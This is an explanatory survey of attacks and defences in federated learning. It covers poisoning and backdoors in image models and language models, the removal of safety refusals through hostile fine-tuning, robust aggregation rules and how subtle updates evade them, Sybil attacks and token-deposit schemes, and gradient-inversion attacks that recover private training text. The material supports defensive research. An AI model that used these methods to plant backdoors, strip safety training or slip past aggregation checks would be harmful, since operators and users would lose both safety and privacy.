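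Other attackers plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes backdoors triggered by a natural feature, such as stripes behind a car in a photograph, from those triggered by a mark the attacker adds. In both cases the model handles other inputs correctly, so testing its overall accuracy is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

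An attacker can pursue any of these aims by poisoning data or by poisoning the model. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training examples, and the client trains on them with its normal software. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and can send any update. Model poisoning is more powerful, but the attacker usually has to break into the device or own it.

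### Why a plain average has no defence

Suppose five clients propose changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 50 to one parameter. The average is 10.8, although four of the five proposed about 1. The median is 1.0.

An attacker who can guess what the honest clients will send can choose the exact average. If four honest clients send changes that add up to 4.0, an attacker who sends −9 makes the average −1 and reverses the direction of training. With 999 honest clients that each propose 1, the attacker has to send −1,999 to get the same average, but a plain average doesn't prevent this. If the server weights clients by the number of examples they report, an attacker can also gain influence by exaggerating that number.

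### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Robust aggregation rules limit the effect of extreme updates. The coordinate-wise median sets each parameter to the middle of the clients' values and requires a majority of clients to be honest. The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest, so it needs more than 2f clients.

Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares whole updates. With n clients, of which up to f are hostile, it scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then adopts the update with the lowest score. It needs more than 2f + 2 clients. In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so each score uses the two nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, while the update of 50 scores about 4,800. Multi-Krum repeats this selection several times and averages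 the chosen updates.

Norm bounding, a simpler rule, shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit to that limit, then takes a plain average. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the five proposals. Its last column gives the no-attack accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues report for an image-recognition task with 1,000 clients whose data differed.

| Rule | Result for 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 50 | Accuracy without an attack |
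|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.8 | 86.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 1.03 | 86.6% |
| Krum | 1.0 | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum | Depends on how many it selects | 86.2% |
| Norm bounding, with a limit of 1.5 | 1.1 | 86.6% |

Krum probably does badly here because it uses one client's update per round and discards the rest. Multi-Krum averages several and loses almost nothing.

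These rules can tolerate a larger share of hostile clients than Byzantine agreement can, because a trusted server sends everyone the same result. But the median, the trimmed mean and Krum require the server to see each client's update, which some privacy methods prevent.

### The case for robust aggregation

The argument that such rules make training safe has three premises:

1. Attackers are a minority of the clients in every round.
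2. Honest clients' updates lie close together.
3. Harmful updates lie far from honest ones.

If all three hold, a rule that stays near most of the updates will exclude the harmful ones or limit their effect, and the model will turn out much as it would have with honest clients alone.

A hostile minority of the population can still make up half or more of the clients in a single round, because the server picks clients at random. If 10% of a large population is hostile and the server picks ten clients per round, at least half of them will be hostile in about 0.16% of rounds. The chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 rounds is about 80%. Krum can tolerate at most three attackers among ten clients, and about 13 of the 1,000 rounds will have more than that. When many clients are available, the server can fix this fairly easily by picking 100 per round, which makes a hostile majority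 extremely unlikely.

### Harm that does not look like distance

Attackers can avoid standing out by making small shifts in the same direction. Suppose a parameter is already at its best value, and five honest clients propose changes of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 because of random noise in their data. Their average and median are both 0. If two attackers each send −0.2, the average falls to about −0.06 and the median to −0.1.

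| Rule | Result with two attackers |
|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.06 |
| Coordinate-wise median | −0.1 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two values at each end | −0.1 |
| Krum | −0.2 |

Every robust rule moves the parameter further than the plain average does, even though there are enough honest clients to meet each rule's condition. Krum selects the attackers' value because three updates now match it exactly.

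*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) explains that such shifts are hard to detect in any one round but can accumulate until training fails. The remedy is to track each client over time. If an honest client's errors are independent from round to round, averaging 100 of its updates reduces the noise to about a tenth, while an attacker's steady push of −0.2 stays the same size. Averaging also preserves steady differences between honest clients, so it works best when their data are similar.

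Comparing updates by distance can also miss a large change to a few parameters. The digit recogniser from the early experiments on federated averaging had 199,210 parameters. If each one has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, two honest updates will typically be about 6.3 apart. Changing one parameter by 1, which is 100 times the noise, increases that distance by only about 1%. This would barely affect Krum's distance scores, whereas a coordinate-wise median would exclude the change unless many clients made it.

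Honest clients have little data to counteract backdoors that target rare inputs. If no honest client has a photograph of a car in front of stripes, no honest update directly corrects what the model does with one. An attacker can therefore plant the backdoor with modest changes that may fall within the normal variation between clients. Karimireddy and colleagues designed their rules to protect overall accuracy, and in 2020 they described defending against such backdoors as an open problem.

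### When honest clients look like attackers

Suppose ten phones are training a shared keyboard model, and one parameter affects how the model handles a word from a rare dialect. Eight phones propose no change to that parameter, and two propose a change of 1. If the two phones belong to honest speakers of the dialect, the correct average is 0.2. If they belong to attackers, it should be 0, because only the other eight updates are honest.

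The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule based on them must give the same result. A result of 0.1 is wrong by 0.1 in each case, and any other result is wrong by more in one of them. The median, Krum and a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end all give 0. They block the attackers but also prevent the dialect speakers from ever influencing this parameter.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the error for groups of any size. Let δ be the share of clients that may be hostile and D the distance between their update and everyone else's. The two possible correct answers are 0 and δD, so some case has an error of at least δD/2. If everyone is honest, the variance of the updates is ζ² = δ(1 − δ)D². Substituting for D gives

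worst squared error ≥ δζ² / (4(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.2 and D = 1, ζ² is 0.16 and the limit is 0.01, or 0.1². When δ is small, the limit is roughly proportional to δζ², so it grows with both the hostile share and the differences between honest clients. Adding clients does not reduce it if those two quantities stay the same.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove lower bounds for training as a whole and conclude that differences between clients' data can make it impossible to reach the exact optimum. This limit does not apply when the model is flexible enough to fit every client's data at once, because the honest clients' slopes then agree at the optimum and the server can identify it. A server can also do better if it has information beyond the updates, such as its own representative data set, but people use ordinary federated learning partly because the server lacks one.

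Existing rules often did much worse than this limit requires. The table shows Karimireddy and colleagues' results for recognising handwritten digits. The tests without attackers had 20 clients and many more examples of some digits than of others. In the tests with attackers, 5 of 25 clients copied the updates of one honest client. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping limits how far each update can pull the result from an initial guess.

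| Rule | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, differing data | Five copycats, similar data | Five copycats, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

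When clients held different data, Krum and the two medians lost accuracy even though every client was honest. The resulting models had learned only the two or three most common digits. Taking a median can even stop learning completely. If three honest clients each submit an update that changes a different parameter by 1, each of those parameters receives one 1 and two 0s, so the median is 0 and the model doesn't change.

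The copycats send updates identical to an honest client's, so no filter can reliably remove them. They do harm by giving that client's data too much influence. The plain average resisted them better than any of the other rules, and only clipping came close.

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, called bucketing, puts updates into random groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. If half the clients send −1 and half send 1, many groups of two will average 0, so their median is more likely to equal the true average. But one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. With 20 clients, 4 attackers can corrupt 4 of 10 averages in groups of two, and 4 of 7 in groups of three.

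Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with suitable group sizes, bucketing keeps the expected squared error proportional to δζ² for Krum and the geometric median. This requires fewer than a quarter of clients to be hostile for Krum, and fewer than half for the geometric median. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) argues that these results hold only on average, because an unlucky grouping may not reduce the differences at all. The paper's method replaces each update with an average of its nearest neighbours, and it estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing throughout the reported experiment. Neither method can tell the dialect speakers from attackers. If the ten phones are put in groups of two, at most two of the five group averages include a dialect speaker, so the median of those averages is still 0.

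### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that attacks work in the laboratory but argue that the usual assumptions are unrealistic. Many studies let attackers control up to a quarter of the clients. For Google's keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Google, tested much smaller shares. These are the results when updates are combined by a plain average, the only rule they knew of in real applications.

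| Task | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They call these results highly robust, and they do contradict earlier claims that one hostile client can always stop a plain average from working. But on two of the tasks, one hostile client in 10,000 lowered accuracy by 9 or 10 percentage points, which most operators would consider serious.

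Their evidence for simple defences is stronger. With a robust rule, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings when 1% of clients were hostile, and norm bounding did about as well as more elaborate methods. Limiting the number of examples each client can contribute also protected well against data poisoning, because larger sets of mislabelled examples produced larger updates. For groups of hospitals or banks, data poisoning had no effect even on a plain average. The team considered model poisoning unlikely in such groups because members are bound by contract and use professionally maintained software.

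These experiments measured overall accuracy and did not test backdoors, which a small share of hostile clients may still be able to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents that trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, it did not work. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

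The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts a trained model to particular tasks. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed.

All of this training was central, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to federated learning. A hospital that takes part in every round could supply 250 poisoned examples by itself, and adding more honest hospitals might not protect the model much. Most phones, by contrast, take part rarely. If 25 of 10 million phones are hostile and phones take part 50,000 times in total, hostile phones are expected to take part only 0.125 times, so the attacker's share of the population still matters. Averaging and norm bounding also reduce each client's effect in ways that central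 training does not.

Souly and colleagues studied simple backdoors and did not test whether those planted early in training survive later safety training. Continued training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors. Their result is therefore a reason to test federated systems against a fixed number of poisoned examples as well as a fixed percentage of hostile clients.

### Attacks on safety training

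Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo this. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish backdoors from a more general weakening of safety that needs no trigger. They found that even harmless training examples could weaken some models' refusals.

Hostile clients can cause this weakening deliberately by training on unsafe instructions and answers. According to *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Rui Ye and colleagues showed this in 2024 and found that traditional robust rules failed to stop such clients.

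In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured the damage using Ye's method of building the training data. Ten clients, each with 500 examples, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by training only small adapters. The server picked three clients in each of 100 rounds. The table gives results for one combination of honest and harmful data. The two safety columns show the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a set of text patterns and a language-model judge classed as safe. GPT-5-mini scored usefulness on ordinary requests.

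| Hostile clients | Safe, by text patterns | Safe, by language-model judge | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 75.8% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 60.8% | 20.8% | 3.2 |
| 30% | 51.7% | 14.8% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 45.8% | 7.7% | 3.3 |

Usefulness rose slightly while safety collapsed, so an operator who tested only the model's usefulness would have missed the attack.

Robust aggregation rules gave little protection. With 30% hostile clients, Multi-Krum raised the judge's safety figure from 14.8% to 20.6%, but the trimmed mean lowered it to 11.4%. With another set of honest conversations, both rules scored below plain averaging on this measure.

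However, this was a hard test for these rules. Krum needs at least five clients in a round to tolerate one attacker, but each round had only three. With three hostile clients among the ten, a random selection of three has a hostile majority 18% of the time. The results show that the rules fail in small federations of this kind, but they don't establish how the rules would perform with hundreds of clients per round.

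Tao and colleagues' defence uses a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate whether an update came from harmful training. The estimate is based on the adapter in the model's first layer and ignores the size of the change, so it depends on the update's direction instead of its distance from other updates. The server gives suspicious clients less weight and skips any round in which most clients look hostile. The strongest version raised the judge's figure to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.8% for a group with no hostile clients. The figure was still 75.4% when half the clients were hostile, a share at which robust rules lose their guarantees. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, it was 96.9% with 30% hostile clients.

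The probe has to learn in advance what harmful updates look like, and its training examples came from the same collections as the simulated attacks, although the team excluded overlapping samples. It may do worse against attackers who use other data or who know about the probe and try to evade it. Clients must also start their adapters from the same random values used to train the probe, and a probe trained for one model may not work on another. In the strongest version, each client trains a second adapter that the server uses only for detection. A hostile client that controls its own software could presumably train this second adapter on harmless data.

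### Harmful data on honest clients

Defenses that assume attackers are a minority of clients fail when every client is honest but holds some bad data. Private messages may contain abuse, and companies may collect conversations in which outsiders have planted poisoned examples. Recent methods therefore filter the examples on each client instead of excluding suspicious clients.

Zhu and colleagues simulated the accidental case with ten clients training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on roughly 16,000 examples, about 40% of them harmful. The training raised the model's rate of compliance with a standard set of harmful requests from 10.8% to 30.8%. The model then scored 33.9% on a test of truthfulness, compared with 45.8% after training on harmless data only.

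Their defence puts a filter with 25 million parameters on each device. They used Llama Guard 3, a Meta safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, to train the filter to recognise unsafe requests. When the filter flags an example, the client trains the model to prefer a refusal to the harmful answer. This reduced compliance with unsafe requests to 14.0%, while deleting the flagged examples reduced it only to 25.6%. The model still answered 94.4% of safe requests that resembled unsafe ones.

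The filter left some of the damage unrepaired. Truthfulness recovered only to 38.9%, and an attack using repeatedly rewritten requests succeeded 61% of the time, which was better than the original model's 67% but still unsafe. The researchers created much of the harmful data by reversing people's preferences between pairs of answers, so the 40% share may not resemble what real devices hold.

In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when outsiders deliberately poison examples that end up on honest clients. They divided question-answering data evenly among 25 clients and poisoned 10% of each client's examples. The triggers made the model add a sentence urging the user to click a harmful link. Some triggers were inserted words or sentences, and another was a biblical style of writing. The table counts the cases, across four data sets and four kinds of trigger, in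 which the backdoor worked on more than 90% of inputs containing the trigger.

| Defence | Tests in which the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| None | 13 of 16 |
| Krum | 12 of 16 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12 of 16 |
| Trimmed mean | 13 of 16 |
| ProtegoFed | 0 of 16 |

The robust rules failed because every update was poisoned, so none stood out. ProtegoFed looks for the individual poisoned examples instead. Each client computes how every example would change part of the model, then groups examples with similar effects. A client with few examples may group them badly or mistake the poisoned group for the clean one, so each client sends the centre of its largest group to the server, which combines the centres from most clients and returns a common reference point. The client then groups its examples again and keeps only those in the same group as the reference point.

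In one test with ten clients, an existing filter that each client ran without this exchange found only 49% of the poisoned examples, and the backdoor still worked 86% of the time. ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of poisoned examples across its main tests and reduced the backdoor's success to zero in every case, with little effect on normal accuracy. But the method assumes that all clients follow it honestly and that most of the data overall are clean. Zhao and colleagues present it as an addition to defences against hostile clients, not a replacement.

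It is also unclear from their figures whether the share or the number of poisoned examples mattered. Three of the data sets had 5,000 training examples, so 10% meant 500 poisoned examples in total, or 20 per client. The total is of the same order of magnitude as the 250 poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used in central training, though the tasks and backdoors were different.

### Whether honest training can remove a backdoor

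Honest updates can gradually weaken a backdoor that is already in the model. Seddik and colleagues call this absorption and tested whether it could serve as a defence. They simulated 100 trainers taking turns to update an image classifier, ResNet-18. Half of the trainers were hostile and used a small patch of pixels as the backdoor's trigger.

Absorption did almost nothing by itself, and the backdoor worked 99.5% of the time at the end. Their mathematical model helps to explain why. They estimated that two hostile steps could plant the backdoor and that it could survive 27 honest ones. In the model, removing it therefore takes 28 honest steps in a row, since any hostile step restores it. If q is the chance that a step is honest, the expected wait is

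(1 − q²⁸) / ((1 − q)q²⁸)

This is about 181 steps if 90% of trainers are honest, but more than 500 million if half are.

Seddik and colleagues then added random checks on 10% of the steps, assuming a check would catch a hostile step 90% of the time. Each time the owner caught a hostile update, it rejected the update and cut the trainer's weight by 20%, which made that trainer less likely to be selected. A trainer caught ten times would keep about 11% of its original weight. With these checks, the backdoor's success rate fell to 7.2%, while accuracy on normal images stayed at 80%. The checks added less than 3% to the running time.

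The defence assumes that attackers don't know when training will end. Otherwise they could save their hostile steps for the last few rounds, when too little honest training remains to remove the backdoor. The experiment also used one trainer at a time and a small image classifier, so it does not show how quickly averaging would remove a backdoor from a language model. Its trainers worked on data that the owner could use to check their steps, which ordinary federated learning does not allow.

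## Deciding who counts as a member

A trainer penalised by Seddik and colleagues' checks would return to full weight if it could register again under a new name. Every limit on the share of bad members has the same weakness, because it assumes there is a way to count members. Seven honest members can reach exact agreement despite three hostile ones, but a single hostile computer that joins under four names exceeds that limit. A coordinate-wise median over 20 honest clients fails once an attacker has opened 21 accounts, and opening them may cost nothing.

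In a Sybil attack, one participant gains influence by posing as many members. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that a group without a central authority can't rule out such attacks, except under unrealistic assumptions about its members' resources and coordination. Suppose the group gives every applicant one minute to solve a puzzle, and the slowest honest computer can only just do it. A computer 50 times as fast can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and pass as 50 members. If the group tests applicants at different times, even a slow computer can pass repeatedly, each time under a new identity.

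### What each admission rule assumes

| Admission rule | What limits an attacker | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Central register | One identity for each applicant | Someone trustworthy can tell that applicants are distinct |
| Deposit | Money at risk with each submission | Money is scarce, and the group can recognise bad submissions |
| Proof of work | Computing power | Honest members have most of it |
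| Proof of stake | Money held in the system | Honest members hold most of it |
| Reputation | A record of accepted contributions | Past conduct predicts future conduct, and new identities start with little influence |

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks. The authority has to check that each applicant is a different entity, in practice by hand or in person, and cancel lost or stolen identities. This is easy for a dozen hospitals, but a network of anonymous volunteers would have to give up its anonymity.

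Proof of work and proof of stake avoid the problem by not counting members. Under proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, members compete to solve puzzles, so dividing one computer's effort among ten names gains nothing. But it consumes energy even when no one is attacking, which makes it a poor choice for small battery-powered robots. Under proof of stake, influence depends on how many tokens (scarce units of money that the system tracks) a member holds. Dividing them among ten names also gains nothing, but one rich member can outvote a thousand poor ones.

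### A token economy for physical robots

*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) reports tests of deposits on up to 24 small wheeled robots. The robots had to estimate how much of a tiled floor was white (the correct answer was 25%). Each robot kept a copy of a blockchain and ran its smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that gives every member the same result.

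A robot had to deposit 40 tokens to send an estimate. The contract collected as many estimates as there were robots and averaged them. In later rounds, before averaging, it rejected any estimate more than 20 percentage points from the swarm's current one. Robots whose estimates it accepted got their deposits back, plus an equal share of the deposits that others had lost. If 3 robots out of 16 lost their deposits, the other 13 shared 120 tokens and gained about 9.2 each. Every robot also received 20 tokens when the blockchain reached blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This income let every robot afford to start sending estimates, but one that kept losing its deposits could soon send very few.

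With 9 of the 24 robots always reporting 0%, the swarm's median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, while a plain average would have been wrong by about 9 points. The team ran each setting five times with physical robots and 20 times in simulation. In simulated swarms of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them reporting 0%, the median error stayed below 3 points.

These false reports were easy to detect, but less extreme ones can pass. When the swarm's estimate is 25%, the contract accepts any report between 5% and 45%. Three robots out of 24 that always sent the lowest acceptable figure could pull the estimate down to about 22.1% without losing a deposit. If the swarm simply averaged all reports, the three could send 0% and pull the estimate only slightly lower, to 21.9%. Strobel and colleagues expected honest robots to outweigh such attacks. They suggest that robots first send a coded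 commitment to their estimate and reveal the number later, so that no robot can adjust its report after seeing the others. This wouldn't stop the three robots, because they need only the swarm's previous estimate to choose their reports.

The experiment also didn't test a Sybil attack, because the list of robots was fixed before each run. The income of 20 tokens depends on that list, because without it every false identity would collect the income too. For swarms that robots can join later, Strobel and colleagues propose paying the income only to established members, who could lend tokens to newcomers in return for a share of their rewards. A member that lent tokens to a bad newcomer would lose them.

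### Training a shared model without a server

*Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (Pacheco, De Vos and colleagues, 2024) replaces the server in federated learning with a similar system. In the simulation, 15 robots drove around an arena five metres square, recorded one another's paths and trained a model with 2,848 parameters to predict them. Every 100 seconds, each robot fetched the shared model from the blockchain, trained it on recent data and submitted the result. Once seven robots had submitted, a smart contract merged their models by federated averaging.

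Without protection, one faulty robot that submitted random parameters was enough to keep the model from converging. The team then added three defences:

1. Each robot starts with 21 tokens and deposits 5 with every submission. If all its submissions fail, it can make only four.
2. The contract rejects a model, and keeps the deposit, if its parameters differ from those of the last shared model by more than 0.05 on average. Honest models differed by about 0.01. The faulty robots' random parameters, which lay between −0.5 and 0.5, would differ by about 0.25 or more.
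3. The contract measures how far each of the seven remaining models is from the shared one and finds the median distance. The two models whose distances are furthest from that median lose tokens to the other five. If all seven robots used equal amounts of data, the two lose 2.5 tokens each and the five gain 1 each.

The second defence dealt with faulty robots. Even with seven of them, the model reached about the same accuracy, but it completed fewer rounds because collecting seven acceptable submissions took longer.

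Malicious robots were harder to stop. They submitted an earlier shared model unchanged, which was close enough to pass as honest work but slowed the training. The ranking reliably took tokens from them when there were three or fewer. Four can all end up in the same round, where they are a majority of the seven robots. The median distance is then that of a copied model, so the contract penalises the honest robots.

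If the seven submissions were drawn at random from the 15 robots, malicious robots would have a majority in about 2.6% of rounds when there were four of them and 10% when there were five. These majorities are too rare to fully explain why five or more malicious robots tended to gain tokens. The ranking can also go wrong when only three of the seven submissions are copies. Suppose the copies are at distance 0 from the shared model and the four honest models are at 0.006, 0.010, 0.014 and 0.020. The median distance is 0.006, and the copies are closer to it than the honest models at 0.014 and 0.020 are, so the robots whose training changed the model most lose tokens.

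The team also simulated "smart" robots that collected no data and did no training. A smart robot calculated how much the shared model's parameters had changed on average in the last round, then changed each parameter by a random amount of about that size. According to the published formula, it only increased parameters, so it imitated the size of a real update but not its direction. This was enough to earn rewards because the ranking is based only on distance. Smart robots consistently gained more tokens than honest ones, especially when there were three or more smart robots.

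They affected the model about as much as the malicious robots did. The greater danger is that they could save up tokens while honest robots ran out, then work together to corrupt the model. Pacheco and colleagues pointed out this risk but did not simulate it.

They also present the deposit as protection against Sybil attacks, but every run had 15 known robots. If an attacker could register false robots and each arrived with 21 tokens, the deposit would offer little protection. As in Strobel and colleagues' swarm, the deposit limits what each identity can do, so it works only if someone has already limited the number of identities.

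### Detecting Sybils by their similarity

A server can also look for false identities among clients it has already admitted. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) proposes a method called FoolsGold, based on the idea that one attacker's accounts all push the model towards the same goal. The server adds up each client's updates over time and compares the totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for totals that point in the same direction and 0 for totals at right angles. It then reduces the influence of clients whose totals are unusually alike. FoolsGold doesn't require knowing how many accounts the attacker has.

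FoolsGold reverses the reasoning behind Krum, which favours updates that lie close to others. It relies on honest clients having different data, so it could penalise honest people who happen to write alike. It would also work poorly in a run like Covenant-72B, where participants trained on portions of one text collection and their honest updates should be similar. If an attacker uses only one account, FoolsGold has no duplicates to compare.

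### Open training runs that pay contributors

Paying people for updates gives them a reason to fake the work. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. A participant can copy someone else's update and submit it before the round closes, or register several times and submit the same update under each name. Both are free riding, which means benefiting from a joint effort without contributing to it.

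Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of text to train on in every round. A validator then measures how much the participant's update improves the model on that text and on other text chosen at random. If the participant trained on the assigned text, the update should usually improve the model more on that text than on the random text. An update copied from another participant should not consistently help more on either. The validator tracks these comparisons over many rounds and combines them with a rating of how useful the participant's updates are.

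The team used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own tokens. Anyone could join without approval. For the first half of the run, the model improved faster per round than a centrally trained comparison model, which suggests that some participants did more than the minimum. The team could not measure how much data each participant processed.

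Gauntlet discourages people from splitting their equipment among several names by basing each participant's payment on the square of how far their score exceeds the lowest score. Suppose ten processors would score 10 points above the lowest if they worked together, but only 1 point above it each if they worked alone. Their total share would be proportional to 100 under one name and 10 under ten names. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a different system on the same network, which pays participants in proportion to the work they do instead of giving everything to the winner.

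In each round, Gauntlet merged the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants with equal weight, a different rule from the one it used for payment. An attacker willing to earn less could therefore gain influence by running eight good identities instead of one excellent one, though it would have to do useful work under all eight before misusing them. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet can miss some malicious behaviour and that a bad update can do damage before the validator lowers its sender's score. Rescaling the updates, as in the Covenant-72B run, limits this damage.

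The Covenant-72B run used a later version of Gauntlet. The figure of at least 70 participants counts network identities. Lidin and colleagues call it a lower bound because an identity can change owners. But one owner may also have held several identities, so the number of separate people or companies is uncertain. An average of 24.4 identities submitted updates in each round, seven or eight more than the validator accepted. The run kept spare participants ready to replace any that left, so the difference doesn't measure cheating.

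Validators have to be counted too, and Bittensor counts them by stake. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the most stake supplied the list of accepted participants. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed nearly two years of records from the network's 64 subnets, each of which is a separate market for one kind of AI work. In more than half of them, under 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake. Validators' rewards followed their stake closely, with correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95. For the people doing the AI work, rewards correlated with performance scores at only 0.10 to 0.30.

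Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, and their data end in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed its rules. Their figures may understate the concentration, since one person can own many wallets. One remedy they propose is a cap on how much stake counts for each wallet, but an owner above the cap could move the excess to new wallets, so the cap works only if someone can tell which wallets have the same owner.

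### What a shared ledger secures

A shared ledger such as a blockchain gives members a common record of which identity submitted what, and when. A robot can't submit one model to some members and a different one to others, and it can't later deny a message it signed. The record also doesn't depend on any single member. In Strobel and colleagues' swarm of 24, a robot could add at most one in every 13 consecutive entries, so at least 13 robots had to take part to keep the record growing. Nobody can trust the record if attackers control more than half the robots.

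Someone may also control the rules behind the ledger. Covenant AI, which led the Covenant-72B run, left Bittensor in April 2026. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of the network and suspending token payments to Covenant's subnets. Steeves said he had no power to suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

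A ledger that nobody controls can still record false sensor readings. The robots' smart contracts judged submissions by comparing them with the group's own results, so an imitation of the right size could pass. Gauntlet comes closer to measuring quality because it tests whether an update improves the model on actual text. This test is possible because the validator has access to the text that participants train on. A server for hospitals or phones usually has no access to the participants' training data.

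## Keeping contributions private, and what that hides

Hospitals and phone users take part in federated learning because their data stay on the device, where the server has no access to them. However, each client computes its update from its data, so the update can reveal what the data were.

Some model updates reveal the client's data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a next-word prediction network in which each word has at least one parameter that changes only if the client typed that word. Anyone who sees the update can therefore list the words the client typed recently.

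### Working backwards from an update

Recovering data from an update is called gradient inversion (the gradient is the slope of the loss). To see why it can work, suppose a hospital predicts a patient's risk as w₁ × age + w₂ × cholesterol + b, and the loss is half the squared error. The slope for b is then the prediction error, and the slopes for w₁ and w₂ are the error times age and the error times cholesterol. For one patient aged 54 with a cholesterol level of 6.1 and an error of 0.2, the slopes for w₁, w₂ and b are 10.8, 1.22 and 0.2. Dividing the first two by the third gives the patient's exact age and cholesterol level.

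Averaging slopes over a batch makes individual records harder to recover. If the batch also contains a patient aged 30 with a level of 4.0 and an error of 0.3, the average slopes are 9.9, 1.21 and 0.25. Dividing the first two by the third now gives an age of 39.6 and a level of 4.84, which match neither patient.

Larger models rarely allow such a direct solution, so the attacker searches. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, write the usual search as

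minimise over x′, y′: distance(slope of the loss on x′, y′; observed update) + αR(x′)

where x′ and y′ are invented inputs and labels, and R penalises implausible data, such as images with no smooth areas. The attacker starts with random data and adjusts them until they would produce nearly the same update.

Text is harder to adjust gradually because there is no halfway point between two words. Newer attacks rely on the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent each token. The update to one of the model's early layers is a mixture of the lists for the tokens in the batch, so an attacker can test which tokens could be in it. The test stops working when the batch has about as many tokens as each list has numbers, because every token then passes. The limit is 768 tokens for Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 4,096 for the larger GPT-J-6B.

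### What attackers have recovered

Three studies from 2026 recovered text from language models' updates, under different assumptions. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server follows the rules but studies a single client's update, computed in one training step. The attack searches for lists of numbers that fit the mixtures in 15 layers at once. On Google's Gemma-3-4B, with 16-token passages, the recovered text scored 98.8 out of 100 for overlap with the original tokens when the batch held one passage, and 92.2 when it held eight.

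Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, tested longer texts. With 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens in a batch, their attack on GPT-J-6B scored 76.4 on a measure that also accounts for word order, compared with 31.6 for DAGER, an attack from 2024. Their attack could still recover some text from batches of 128.

The third attacker is another client, who never sees anyone else's individual update. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack. The attacker compares the shared model before and after a round to get the average update, then subtracts its own contribution to get the average for everyone else. It builds candidate sentences and keeps those whose effects appear consistently in that average. It then subtracts their effects to reveal sentences with fainter ones, and repeats this until it finds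 no more.

In one test, four other clients each trained Pythia-160M on 32 sentences of up to 16 tokens. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences word for word, and later passes found another 49. None of the sentences the attack produced was wrong. The attack was less reliable on longer texts, and a third of the sentences it produced at 96 tokens were wrong.

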